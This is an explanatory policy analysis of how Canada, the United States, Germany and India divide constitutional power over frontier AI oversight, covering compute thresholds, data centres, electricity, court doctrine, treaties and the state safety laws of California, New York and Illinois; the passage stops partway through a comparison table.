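# Federalism and national oversight of frontier AI: who controls the rules, the power, the land, the data and the purchasing in Canada, the United States, Germany and India

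## What national oversight needs and how four federations divide it

In a federation, the constitution divides power between a central government and regional ones (provinces in Canada, states in the United States and India, Länder in Germany). None of these four constitutions mentions artificial intelligence, so authority over it depends on which level of government handles older subjects such as trade, crime, land and electricity, and the four countries divide those subjects differently. A national government that wants to supervise AI developers may therefore have some of the means to do so and depend on provinces, states or town councils for the rest.

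Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, a single one of which can write software, answer medical questions and plan research. Legislators need a measurable threshold, so they usually set one by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's frontier-safety act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets it at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk" (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

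Few companies work at this level. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the research group Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are American companies or part of one, so for Canada, Germany and India, overseeing frontier AI mostly means overseeing foreign firms.

### The tasks of oversight

Supervising such firms consists of five tasks. A government has to know who is building frontier models, test those models, require safeguards, hear about serious incidents, and be able to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous.

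The EU's AI Act has provisions for all five. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures against the risks it finds. In extreme cases it can request that a developer withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Article 55 also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

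California's act is narrower. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. Violations carry civil penalties, but the act does not let any California official order a test or recall a model.

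A government with the power to test AI models also needs staff who can do it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a blueprint for an American testing requirement and observed that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, could keep up with new releases. It added that, with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. Staffing is a concern in the EU too. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU raise its supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. These problems have more to do with hiring and budgets than with constitutional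 law, and one competent national office could plausibly cover five developers.

Stopping a model is harder, especially once it has been trained. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs (the specialised processors used for AI), while the finished model can run on only a few. The largest openly released models are about a terabyte of data, which anyone can copy, and no inspector could verify that every copy had been deleted. A recall order may therefore bind the developer without removing copies held by others. Barnett works at an institute that wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but the difference in the number of GPUs needed is a technical fact that doesn't depend on that aim.

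### Why computing power is a point of control

Large training runs take place at physical sites, which governments have long experience of regulating. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models. It compares compute with data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models, and finds compute a better target for government control on four properties.

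Computing power is detectable, because training at the frontier takes thousands of chips in large data centres whose size, cooling equipment and power demand are hard to hide. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm can be copied freely. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

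In a federation, these properties fall to different governments. Chips cross borders, and foreign trade is a national responsibility (a European one in Germany's case), so the concentrated supply chain is mostly a matter for export and import controls. The data centre stands in a county or municipality, where it needs a site, a building permit and a grid connection.

That need has grown quickly. Sastry and colleagues described a Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type that trained GPT-4, with a likely capacity above 100 megawatts, and cited an estimate that about 140 data centres of that class existed in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by November 2026 the largest AI site could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware alone, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego. Epoch AI calculates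 that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

No utility can overlook a customer of that size. Epoch AI locates and measures these sites partly from permitting documents, along with satellite images and company statements, so local files already serve as a rough register of where frontier training could happen. Epoch AI estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

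A regulator can confirm from a permit file that a building exists, but can learn little from it about the models inside. Sastry and colleagues caution that most data centres also host other work, so operators would have to report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems. Ansari adds that regulators cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power consumption alone. The compute figures that developers report are no more reliable, because the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have not set up any independent technical means of checking them.

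The thresholds also become less reliable over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years; at the fast end, in about seven months. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a developer can also raise a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. California has provided for a yearly review of its definitions from 2027, but a review can only respond to changes that have already happened. Compute is a good guide to where frontier training can take place, but a weaker guide to which models are dangerous.

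### How a constitution divides the work

Federal constitutions list subjects and assign each to a level of government. In Canada, section 91 of the Constitution Act, 1867 gives Parliament banking, patents and the criminal law, and section 92 gives the provinces municipal institutions and local works (Department of Justice Canada, *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*). These lists are exclusive, so a province cannot write its own patent law. Canada's Library of Parliament (2019) warns that reading the lists does not usually settle who may act, because new subjects keep appearing that the drafters never considered. Courts have developed tests to decide where those subjects belong.

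Some powers are concurrent, which means that both levels may legislate. The Reserve Bank of India's *Constitutional Framework for Allocation of Functions and Finance* records that electricity is a concurrent power in India, so Parliament and a state legislature can each pass an electricity law. Concurrent powers need a rule for conflicts, and it usually favours the centre. Under section 95 of the Canadian act, a provincial law on agriculture or immigration has effect only as far as it is not "repugnant" to a federal one. On old-age pensions, however, section 94A protects the provincial law from a conflicting federal one.

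Residual power covers subjects that the constitutional lists leave out, and AI is an obvious candidate. India's Union List, in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Seventh Schedule*, ends with an entry that gives Parliament any matter absent from the other two lists. Canada's Parliament may also make laws for "Peace, Order, and good Government" on matters outside the provincial list. The United States and Germany leave unlisted subjects to the states and the Länder. On paper, this favours the national governments of Canada and India. The difference is smaller in practice because the US and German national governments have broad listed powers over commerce and economic affairs, while Canada's provinces hold a wide power over "Property and Civil Rights".

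When a valid national law displaces a state or provincial law, this is called preemption in the United States, paramountcy in Canada and repugnancy in India. For example, a draft US federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a law sets a ceiling on state regulation, whereas a national floor would let a state such as California set stricter requirements than the federal government.

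A constitution can give the power to make a law and the power to administer it to different governments. In India, the same government usually holds both. *Enumeration of Legislative Powers in India* (2023), a paper from the prime minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM), explains that executive power is as wide as legislative power at each level of government. American federal agencies likewise carry out federal statutes, and Congress cannot order state officials to do it for them. In Germany, the federal government can set a rule and rely on the sixteen states (Länder) to apply it. The federal parliament writes the law on industrial pollution, for example, and Länder offices issue the permits and inspect the plants.

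Germany also has a third level of government above the federal one, the European Union. Article 23 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets the federation transfer powers to the EU, and the AI Act rests on such powers. Article 88 of the act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the duties of general-purpose model developers, and the Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. Neither the German federal government nor the Bavarian government can fine OpenAI for breaching those duties. Christoph sees an advantage in central enforcement, since 27 national data-protection authorities have enforced Europe's privacy law slowly and unevenly. The AI Office does not issue building permits in Bavaria or connect anything to the grid.

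### Who holds each lever

A lever here is any means by which a government can influence AI development. The table shows which level of government controls each lever and the main constitutional provision behind that control.

| | Canada | United States | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety rules for developers** | Unsettled: Parliament (s. 91, opening words; s. 91(2), trade; s. 91(27), criminal law) or provinces (s. 92(13)) | Congress (Art. I, § 8, commerce); states unless Congress displaces them (Tenth Amendment; Art. VI) | EU (Art. 23); federation for what the EU leaves open (Art. 74(1) no. 11) | Union (List I, entries 31, 42 and 97) |
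| **Electricity** | Provinces (ss. 92(10), 92A); Parliament for lines between provinces (s. 92(10)(a)) | States for generation and retail supply (Tenth Amendment); Congress for interstate transmission and wholesale trade (Art. I, § 8) | Federation, within EU rules (Art. 74(1) no. 11; Art. 23) | Both, with Union law normally prevailing (List III, entry 38; Art. 254) |
| **Land** | Provinces, and municipalities under them (ss. 92(5), 92(8), 92(13), 109) | States, and municipalities under them (Tenth Amendment); Congress for federal land (Art. IV, § 3) | Federation for planning law (Art. 74(1) nos. 18 and 31); Länder for building codes (Art. 70); municipalities for local plans (Art. 28(2)) | States (List II, entry 18), and local bodies under them (entry 5) |
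| **Data** | Both (ss. 91(2), 92(13)) | Congress (Art. I, § 8); states unless Congress displaces them (Tenth Amendment; Art. VI) | EU (Art. 23); federation (Art. 74(1) no. 11); Länder for their own authorities (Art. 70) | Union (List I, entries 31 and 97) |
| **Purchasing** | Each government for itself (ss. 102, 126) | Each government for itself (Art. I, § 8; Tenth Amendment) | Each government for itself (Art. 109(1)), under EU and federal procedure (Art. 23; Art. 74(1) no. 11) | Each government for itself (Art. 298) |
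| **Administration** | Each level for its own laws (following ss. 91 and 92) | Each level for its own laws (Art. II; Tenth Amendment) | Länder, even for most federal laws (Art. 83); EU for general-purpose models (Art. 23) | Each level for its own laws (Arts. 73, 162); states for concurrent subjects unless Parliament provides otherwise (Art. 73) |

In all four countries, decisions about where a particular site can be built are normally made below the national level. Authority over electricity varies more. A Canadian province has its own constitutional authority over the generating stations on its territory, whereas a German Land can legislate on energy only where the federation has left room. India's states share authority over electricity with the Union but also have authority over water (List II, entry 17), which many data centres need for cooling.

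The national parliaments of Canada and India can move some of these boundaries. Canada's Parliament may bring a work inside a single province under federal authority by declaring it to be "for the general Advantage of Canada" (section 92(10)(c)). India's Parliament may do much the same for an industry by declaring that Union control of it is expedient in the public interest (List I, entry 52). Neither clause mentions data centres. Either could in principle cover them, though using it that way would provoke political opposition.

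A government with formal powers may also be unable to use them. After a Forum of Federations workshop of 17 experts from nine countries in May 2026, Whittington, Thomas and Clinch (2026) reported in *Governing AI in Federal Systems* that resources and skills differ sharply between regional governments, and that national AI strategies stall where the regions cannot carry them out. They also found that AI cuts across the usual division of powers, so infrastructure, energy and data all require agreement between governments, while bodies such as Germany's conference of digital ministers depend on goodwill to reach it. The discussion was largely about governments' own adoption of AI and bears only indirectly on frontier developers.

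Subnational governments' control of energy and land could help national safety rules, block them, or leave them mostly unaffected. Suppose a national regulator concludes that a model still in training is too dangerous to finish. A province in charge of the power supply might help by sharing what it knows about the site or by cutting its power. It might instead obstruct the regulator because it has promised the developer land and cheap electricity. Or its powers might hardly matter, because a county board weighs noise, water and household bills without asking what the machines will train, and because the developer can train somewhere else.

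## Whether national parliaments may regulate AI developers

The question is hardest to answer in Canada, where no court has decided which level of government may regulate the development of AI. Each power that Parliament could rely on comes with a legal test that a loosely drafted law might fail. Parliament's one attempt at a general AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was never tested in court. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

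### What Canada's failed AI act relied on

*Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023) traces the two aims in AIDA's purpose clause to two federal powers under the Constitution Act, 1867. Common requirements for AI systems in international and interprovincial trade drew on the trade and commerce power in section 91(2). A ban on conduct that might seriously harm individuals drew on the criminal law power in section 91(27). Scassa regards trade as the bill's main basis, because its regulatory duties applied only to activities in the course of trade across a provincial or national border. A developer's duty to comply would have depended on whether it was a for-profit business with customers outside its home province or country, so a non-profit laboratory might have been exempt.

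AIDA would have given the federal government considerable powers but little means of halting a training run. According to the technology lawyer Barry Sookman, the industry minister could have demanded records, required an audit at the developer's expense, and ordered a company to stop using or offering a "high-impact" system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and the stop order covered the use of a system rather than its training. A separate offence, with up to five years in prison for individuals, would have applied to anyone who knowingly or recklessly released a dangerous system, but only once the system had caused harm.

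The bills of 2026 do not fill that gap, because they deal with products and personal data. In June, the government introduced Bill C-36, which carries forward the privacy reforms of Bill C-27 without AIDA, according to the AI Governance Tracker. Bill C-34, from the same month, would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", according to the Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

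Suppose Parliament passed a short law covering only frontier models. It would require a federal licence to start a training run above 10²⁶ operations in Canada, or to offer Canadians a model trained at that scale abroad. Applicants would have to test for a few named dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents. A regulator could suspend a run, and training without a licence would be a crime.

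A Canadian court would first identify the law's "pith and substance", meaning its main purpose and effect, and then decide which head of power that subject belongs to. The second step depends heavily on how the court describes the law in the first. "Regulating artificial intelligence" sounds like it touches every provincial subject from hospitals to insurance, while "preventing mass-casualty harm from the most capable models" sounds like public safety.

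### A licence as criminal law

In Canada, a valid criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal law purpose. The licensing law has the first two, so the argument would be about its purpose, and the judges have disagreed on that point.

The Supreme Court of Canada split three ways in *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), but upheld a federal law by five votes to four. (A reference is a government's request for a court's opinion on a legal question.) The law made it a crime to force people to take a genetic test, or reveal the results, as a condition of a contract or service. Quebec objected that this was really insurance and employment law, which belongs to the provinces. The federal Attorney General agreed, so the Quebec Court of Appeal had to appoint an independent lawyer to defend the law, according to the Supreme Court's summary of the case.

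Justice Karakatsanis, writing for three judges, held that Parliament may respond to a "reasoned apprehension of harm" to interests such as privacy, equality and public health without proving any particular degree of harm. Justice Moldaver, writing for two more, upheld the law on the narrower ground that people were avoiding useful tests out of fear and Parliament had ample evidence that this damaged their health. Justice Kasirer and three others dissented and would have required evidence of a well-defined threat. They added that Parliament cannot use the criminal law merely because a technology is new or provincial legislation has a gap.

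Since no single test won five votes, a careful drafter would write the law to satisfy the dissenting judges. They would probably accept a stated purpose of preventing models from helping people build pathogens, supported by test results and expert evidence in the parliamentary record, but they would not accept a preamble about "the risks of AI".

The compute threshold is the weak point, because a training run is harmless in itself and compute is only a rough guide to danger. In 2000 Canada's Supreme Court unanimously upheld federal licensing and registration of firearms as criminal law, although most registered guns never injure anyone. It accepted that a detailed licensing system can still be aimed at public safety. In 2010 a divided Court struck down much of a federal law on assisted reproduction, because several judges saw it as an attempt to set standards for a beneficial branch of medicine.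 A frontier AI licence would resemble the firearms law if it kept to named dangers, but would look more like the reproduction law if it also promoted innovation, fairness and good engineering practice.

Delegation is another concern. *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a 'precarious position'* (Macnab, 2023) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute doubted that the criminal law power could support a statute that left as much to later regulation as AIDA did. Their criticism was fair, because AIDA did not define the systems it covered. It applies less to a law that sets out the threshold, the dangers and the offence in its own text. Delegation also does not invalidate a law by itself. In 1997 the Court upheld, by five votes to four, a pollution law that let ministers decide which substances were toxic.

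### A licence as trade regulation

The trade and commerce power has two branches. One covers trade that crosses a provincial or national border. This branch is useful to Canada because the leading developers are foreign, and offering an American model to Canadian customers is international trade on any ordinary reading. It is less useful for a model that a company trains in Quebec and uses only for its own research. Alex Macfarlane of the Schwartz Reisman team told Macnab that rules under this branch must have a rational and functional connection to cross-border trade, a requirement that would limit what Parliament could add later.

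The other branch, general trade and commerce, covers trade affecting the country as a whole. Since a 1989 case about competition law, judges have used five questions to decide whether a law fits:

- Is it part of a general regulatory scheme?
- Does a regulatory agency oversee the scheme?
- Does the law concern trade as a whole rather than a particular industry?
- Would the provinces, acting together or separately, be constitutionally unable to pass it?
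- Would the scheme fail elsewhere if one province stayed out?

In the 2011 securities reference, the federal government asked the Supreme Court to approve a single national regulator for stocks and bonds. The judges unanimously refused. They accepted that Parliament could act against risks to the whole financial system and collect data nationwide, but the proposed act also governed the daily business of brokers and issuers, which provinces had regulated for decades. The government then drafted a narrower statute that dealt with systemic risk, data collection and related crimes, and left everyday regulation to similar laws that participating provinces would pass. The Court unanimously approved that design in 2018.

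The comparison partly supports a frontier licence. If the danger is a model that could disable banks and payment networks, it resembles systemic financial risk, and a duty to report large training runs resembles the data collection that the judges accepted. But the third question poses a problem, because the law would apply to a handful of companies in one industry. The argument is also weaker if the danger is an epidemic, which has no special connection to trade. Isaac Gazendam, also of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, preferred this branch for AIDA because AI regulation concerns more than trade. "It's about everything," he told Macnab. After the 2011 ruling, such breadth is a reason for judges to be suspicious.

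Scassa notes that the Federal Court of Appeal upheld one digital law, Canada's anti-spam law, under the general trade and commerce power in 2020. But spam is a commercial practice that affects businesses of every kind, so it fits the third question better than model training does.

### A licence as a matter of national concern

Under the national concern doctrine, the Canadian Parliament's "peace, order, and good government" power lets it regulate a matter that by its nature goes beyond the provinces. A six-judge majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld national minimum standards for carbon pricing on this basis in *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021) and restated the test in three steps.

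First, the federal government must show that the matter is important enough to the whole country to deserve consideration. Second, it must show that the matter is single, distinctive and indivisible, meaning that it differs in kind from provincial subjects and that the provinces cannot deal with it. Third, the judges weigh the intrusion on provincial autonomy against the harm that would follow if Parliament could not act. The federal government carries the burden of proof throughout. The judges also urged great caution, because a finding of national concern is permanent and gives Parliament exclusive power over the matter.

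Benoît Pelletier, a law professor and former Quebec minister, argued in Policy Options that AI fails this test. He saw AI as an aggregate of federal and provincial matters with no singleness or indivisibility, and he doubted that the federal government could prove provincial inability. In his view, both levels of government may regulate AI within their own jurisdictions, as they do with health care and the environment. He thought Bill C-27 was valid under the trade and criminal law powers, but he objected to placing a technological advance under federal jurisdiction automatically.

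The Schwartz Reisman researchers disagreed. Macfarlane told Macnab that AI is so pervasive and grows so fast that its regulation concerns the nation as a whole, and that this power would give Parliament room to adapt. But pervasiveness addresses only the first step of the test. The carbon-pricing majority held that a problem does not become federal because it grows or spreads across Canada, and a technology used in every hospital, school and bank looks much like an aggregate of provincial matters. The Court took a similar view of inflation in 1976, when most of the judges thought it too diffuse to be a national concern. The Court still upheld wage and price controls as a temporary response to an emergency. Parliament could use the same emergency power against a dangerous model, but not to run a permanent licensing system. Pelletier's argument seems the better one for AI in general.

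A law on frontier training, by contrast, would leave provinces free to regulate AI in hiring, medicine and teaching. A training run is also hard to divide by province. Frazier argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that a farmer can build separate pens for pigs sold in California, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each American state. If Ontario required a change to the training process, customers in Nova Scotia would receive the changed model too. The argument is weaker for safeguards added after training, which a developer could in principle vary by province.

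The provincial inability test has three parts. The provinces must be constitutionally incapable of passing the law, together or separately; one province's failure to take part must threaten the scheme in the others; and that province's inaction must have grave consequences outside its borders. A province can regulate data centres on its own territory, but it cannot bind other provinces or commit its own future legislatures to a joint scheme. If Alberta stayed out, a developer could train a model there, and that model could still reach everyone. A serious risk of future harm to life satisfies the third part, but the federal government would have to prove that risk.

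One objection is that a Canadian licence would not stop the developer from training in Texas instead. The provinces made a similar argument about carbon, since Canada emits a small share of the world's greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court majority rejected it because every tonne contributes to the damage. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because moving a training run abroad leaves the danger much the same. The part of the licence that covers offering models in Canada would be easier to defend.

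The range of AI systems that count as frontier also changes over time, whereas the majority stressed that greenhouse gases are a specific and precisely identifiable type of pollutant. Judges will hesitate to give Parliament permanent power over such a changeable category. A drafter could reduce the problem by defining the matter by the danger, such as mass-casualty harm across provincial borders, and using the compute threshold only to decide who must apply for a licence.

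A law with a legitimate federal aim can still be unconstitutional, as the Supreme Court of Canada's 2023 ruling on the Impact Assessment Act shows. The act let federal officials review large projects such as mines and dams, many of them under provincial authority. Five of the seven judges found the main part of the scheme unconstitutional for two reasons. First, decision-makers had to weigh an open-ended list of factors, only some of them federal, so they could judge whether the project as a whole was in the public interest. Second, the act defined "effects within federal jurisdiction" far more broadly than the Constitution does. The majority added that courts' ability to correct individual decisions could not make an invalid law valid.

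A frontier licence could easily repeat these mistakes. If the minister could refuse a licence because a data centre would use too much water, or because its owner promised too few jobs, the law would give the minister a general power over provincial projects. The decision would have to be based on the model's dangers, as named in the law.

A narrow law would probably survive. The government could defend it mainly under the criminal law power, under the cross-border trade power where models are imported, and under national concern as a fallback. But the court is divided, so this prediction is uncertain, and a broad law like AIDA would be at greater risk.

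### The United States: broad power over companies, little over states

Congress has a stronger legal basis for regulating AI developers. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce "among the several States", and three Supreme Court cases mark the limits of that power. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court held that Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things moving in it, and activities that substantially affect it. The Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not economic activity. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it let Congress forbid patients in California to grow cannabis at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices held that the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance, although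 the Court upheld the requirement as a tax.

Frontier training falls well within these limits. A developer buys chips from other states and countries, spends very large sums, and usually sells the result nationwide. Even a model kept inside the company would be closer to a commercial product than the cannabis in *Raich* was. *NFIB* would matter only if Congress tried to force a company into the AI business, which a licence requirement for companies already in it does not do.

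Frazier goes further, arguing that only the national government may regulate frontier development, even when Congress has passed no law, while states may regulate local uses. Judges have not adopted that division. The Dormant Commerce Clause, a separate doctrine, limits state laws that burden interstate trade, but it does not determine whether Congress may regulate.

A federal licence faces more serious legal risks from free-speech law and limits on agency power than from federalism. Federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code as speech, so a developer could argue that a licence to train or publish a model restricts expression. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also required agencies to have clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A regulator therefore could not be confident that older statutes on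 trade or defence production would authorise a licensing system.

Federalism restricts how Congress may use the states. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring local police chiefs to run background checks on gun buyers, because Congress may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it applied the same rule to state legislatures, ruling that Congress could not forbid New Jersey to legalise sports betting. Congress could have banned the betting itself, because such a ban would have regulated private people rather than ordered a state to act or not act.

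So Congress can forbid a company to continue a training run, but it cannot order a state's officials to inspect the data centre or a county to withhold the building permit. *Printz* left open whether Congress may require states to hand over information. This matters for oversight because local permit files help to show where large sites are. Congress can also offer money in return for help, within limits set by *NFIB*, in which seven justices found that threatening a state's entire existing Medicaid funding amounted to coercion.

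### India: the unlisted subject goes to Parliament

India's Parliament has the simplest case for regulating AI. Article 246 of the constitution reserves the Union List to Parliament and the State List to the states. Parliament can point to the Union List entries on communications (entry 31) and interstate trade (entry 42). If those entries don't cover AI, it still has the residual power in Article 248 and entry 97.

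The Supreme Court of India made this residual power easy to use in *Union of India v. H. S. Dhillon* (1971), a dispute about a wealth tax that covered farmland. The majority held that when someone challenges an act of Parliament, judges need only ask whether its subject falls within the State List. If it does not, Parliament may legislate, and nobody has to identify the exact entry in the Union List, a shortcut that Canadian government lawyers do not have.

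A state could still argue that a frontier licence is really about industry, public order or trade within its borders, which are all on the State List. Indian courts classify a law by its "pith and substance", meaning its main subject, so they could treat a badly drafted act as a state matter. But Article 246 gives the Union List priority where the lists cannot be reconciled.

On concurrent subjects, such as criminal law, national law prevails over conflicting state law, with one exception. Under Article 254, a conflicting state law can prevail within that state if the President of India approves it. This exception depends on the national government's consent, because the President acts on the advice of the national cabinet and Parliament can override the state law afterwards.

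India's government has held back from AI legislation as a matter of policy. In guidelines published in November 2025, it preferred existing laws and voluntary measures to a separate AI statute.

### Germany: a federal power that the EU has largely taken over

Article 74 of Germany's Basic Law makes "the law relating to economic affairs" a concurrent subject. Under Article 72, the states (Länder) may legislate on concurrent subjects only as long as, and to the extent that, the federation has not. On economic law, the federal parliament (the Bundestag) may legislate only where a national rule is necessary for equivalent living conditions or for the country's legal or economic unity.

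The Federal Constitutional Court enforces this condition strictly. It tightened the test in a 2002 ruling on training for geriatric nurses, and in 2015 it struck down a federal childcare allowance because the government had not shown that a national benefit was necessary. The case for a federal frontier licence would be much stronger, because sixteen different licensing systems for companies that sell one model across Germany would clearly threaten economic unity. The division of powers with the Länder would therefore almost certainly not prevent the federation from acting.

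EU law is the greater obstacle. The AI Act is an internal-market law, meant to replace differing national rules with common ones. According to its first recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation), the act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it allows them to. A German licence for general-purpose models already on the European market would very likely conflict with the act.

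Member states can still regulate in some areas. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Governments may also give workers stronger protection when employers use AI. The act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a German law on training alone might be allowed. But the recital also mentions development, and the act's duties for general-purpose models already cover how a developer trained and tested them, so the Commission could argue that EU law leaves no room for national rules here. Nobody has tested this in court.

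The German constitution thus gives the Bundestag the power to regulate AI developers, but EU law leaves it little room to use that power. A stricter rule for frontier developers would normally require a change in EU law, on which the German government has one vote among 27.

### What a treaty would add

An international agreement on frontier AI would change parliament's powers far more in some of these countries than in others. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) quotes the minister, Evan Solomon, as saying in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on the subject, but a treaty would add less to Parliament's powers in Canada than in India.

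In the 1937 *Labour Conventions* case, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down laws Parliament had passed to carry out three international conventions on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages. It held that the national government could sign treaties on any subject, but that only the provinces could implement promises on provincial subjects. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in the carbon-pricing case that Parliament has no freestanding power to implement treaties. But it also accepted that an international agreement can help to show that a matter differs in kind from provincial ones. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore be evidence at the second step of the national concern test.

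India's constitution takes the opposite approach. Article 253 lets Parliament pass any law needed to implement a treaty or a decision of an international conference, including on subjects the State List reserves for the states. Parliament has used this power broadly. Its Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 cites the decisions of the 1972 Stockholm conference, which produced a declaration but no binding treaty. On that precedent, a declaration from an AI summit might support a licensing law.

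In the United States, a valid treaty can let Congress pass laws that would otherwise be beyond its powers. The Supreme Court established this in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Lower courts had found an early federal law protecting migratory birds to be beyond Congress's powers, but the Supreme Court upheld a later one that implemented a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada. The precedent still stands, but the Court avoided relying on it in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Prosecutors in that case had used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door, car and mailbox, and the Court read the law narrowly so that it did not cover a local assault. Congress has little need of the treaty power to regulate frontier AI, because the commerce power already suffices and a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

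In Germany, the federation conducts foreign relations, but the Länder have long disputed whether it may make treaties on subjects that belong to them alone. Under the Lindau Agreement of 1957, the federation negotiates and signs such treaties but seeks the consent of all the Länder before they become binding. Rules for AI developers are economic law, so a treaty on frontier AI would need this consent only if it also dealt with subjects such as schools or policing. EU law is again more of a constraint, because only the EU may make a treaty that might affect its common rules, and the AI Act contains such rules.

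Treaties can also accommodate federations. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Canada signed in February 2025, lets a federation reserve the right to take on its obligations in line with its own division of powers. Such a clause makes it easier for federations to sign, but it leaves other countries less certain about what the signatory's provinces or states will do.

### How secure national power is in each country

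Of the four national legislatures, India's Parliament has the most secure authority to regulate AI developers. The text of the constitution gives it listed powers, a residual power over subjects not listed, and a treaty power that could support legislation if the other two did not. The United States ranks second. Congress's power over frontier developers is almost as certain today, but it depends more on precedents that later justices could narrow, and Congress cannot compel state officials to help.

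Canada is third. Its Parliament probably has the power to regulate AI developers, but that power is untested. The federal government could reduce the uncertainty before spending money on a regulator by referring a draft law to the Supreme Court, as it did with its proposed securities law, which the Court ruled unconstitutional in 2011. If the Court also ruled against the AI law, the drafters would at least learn what to remove.

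Germany's rank depends on whether the EU's powers are counted as national. Public authority over frontier developers is as secure in Germany as in the United States, but the EU holds most of it. Germany ranks last if only the Bundestag's own powers are counted. If the European Commission declined to act against a dangerous model already on the market, the Bundestag could not simply pass a stricter law of its own.

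## State frontier-safety laws and the fight over preemption

Congress has ample power to regulate frontier AI developers, but as of early December 2026 it has not passed a law to do so, and three states have acted first. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. If Congress preempted these laws before a federal system was working, American oversight would shrink for a time, at least on paper.

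The three existing state frontier-safety laws conflict very little, although the case for preempting them rests largely on the claim that developers face conflicting rules. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors of one federal bill promised a uniform standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations".

### Three similar laws

New York and Illinois use the same thresholds as California and also require large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which California's SB 53 defines as the risk that a frontier model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI calls the transparency provisions of the three laws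 "substantially identical" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

The similarity is deliberate. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to model it on California's law. The remaining differences concern deadlines, audits and penalties, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes most of them.

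| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| **Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties** | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| **Usual deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Ownership filings with the state** | No | Yes | Yes |
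| **Whistleblower protection in the act** | Yes | No | Yes |
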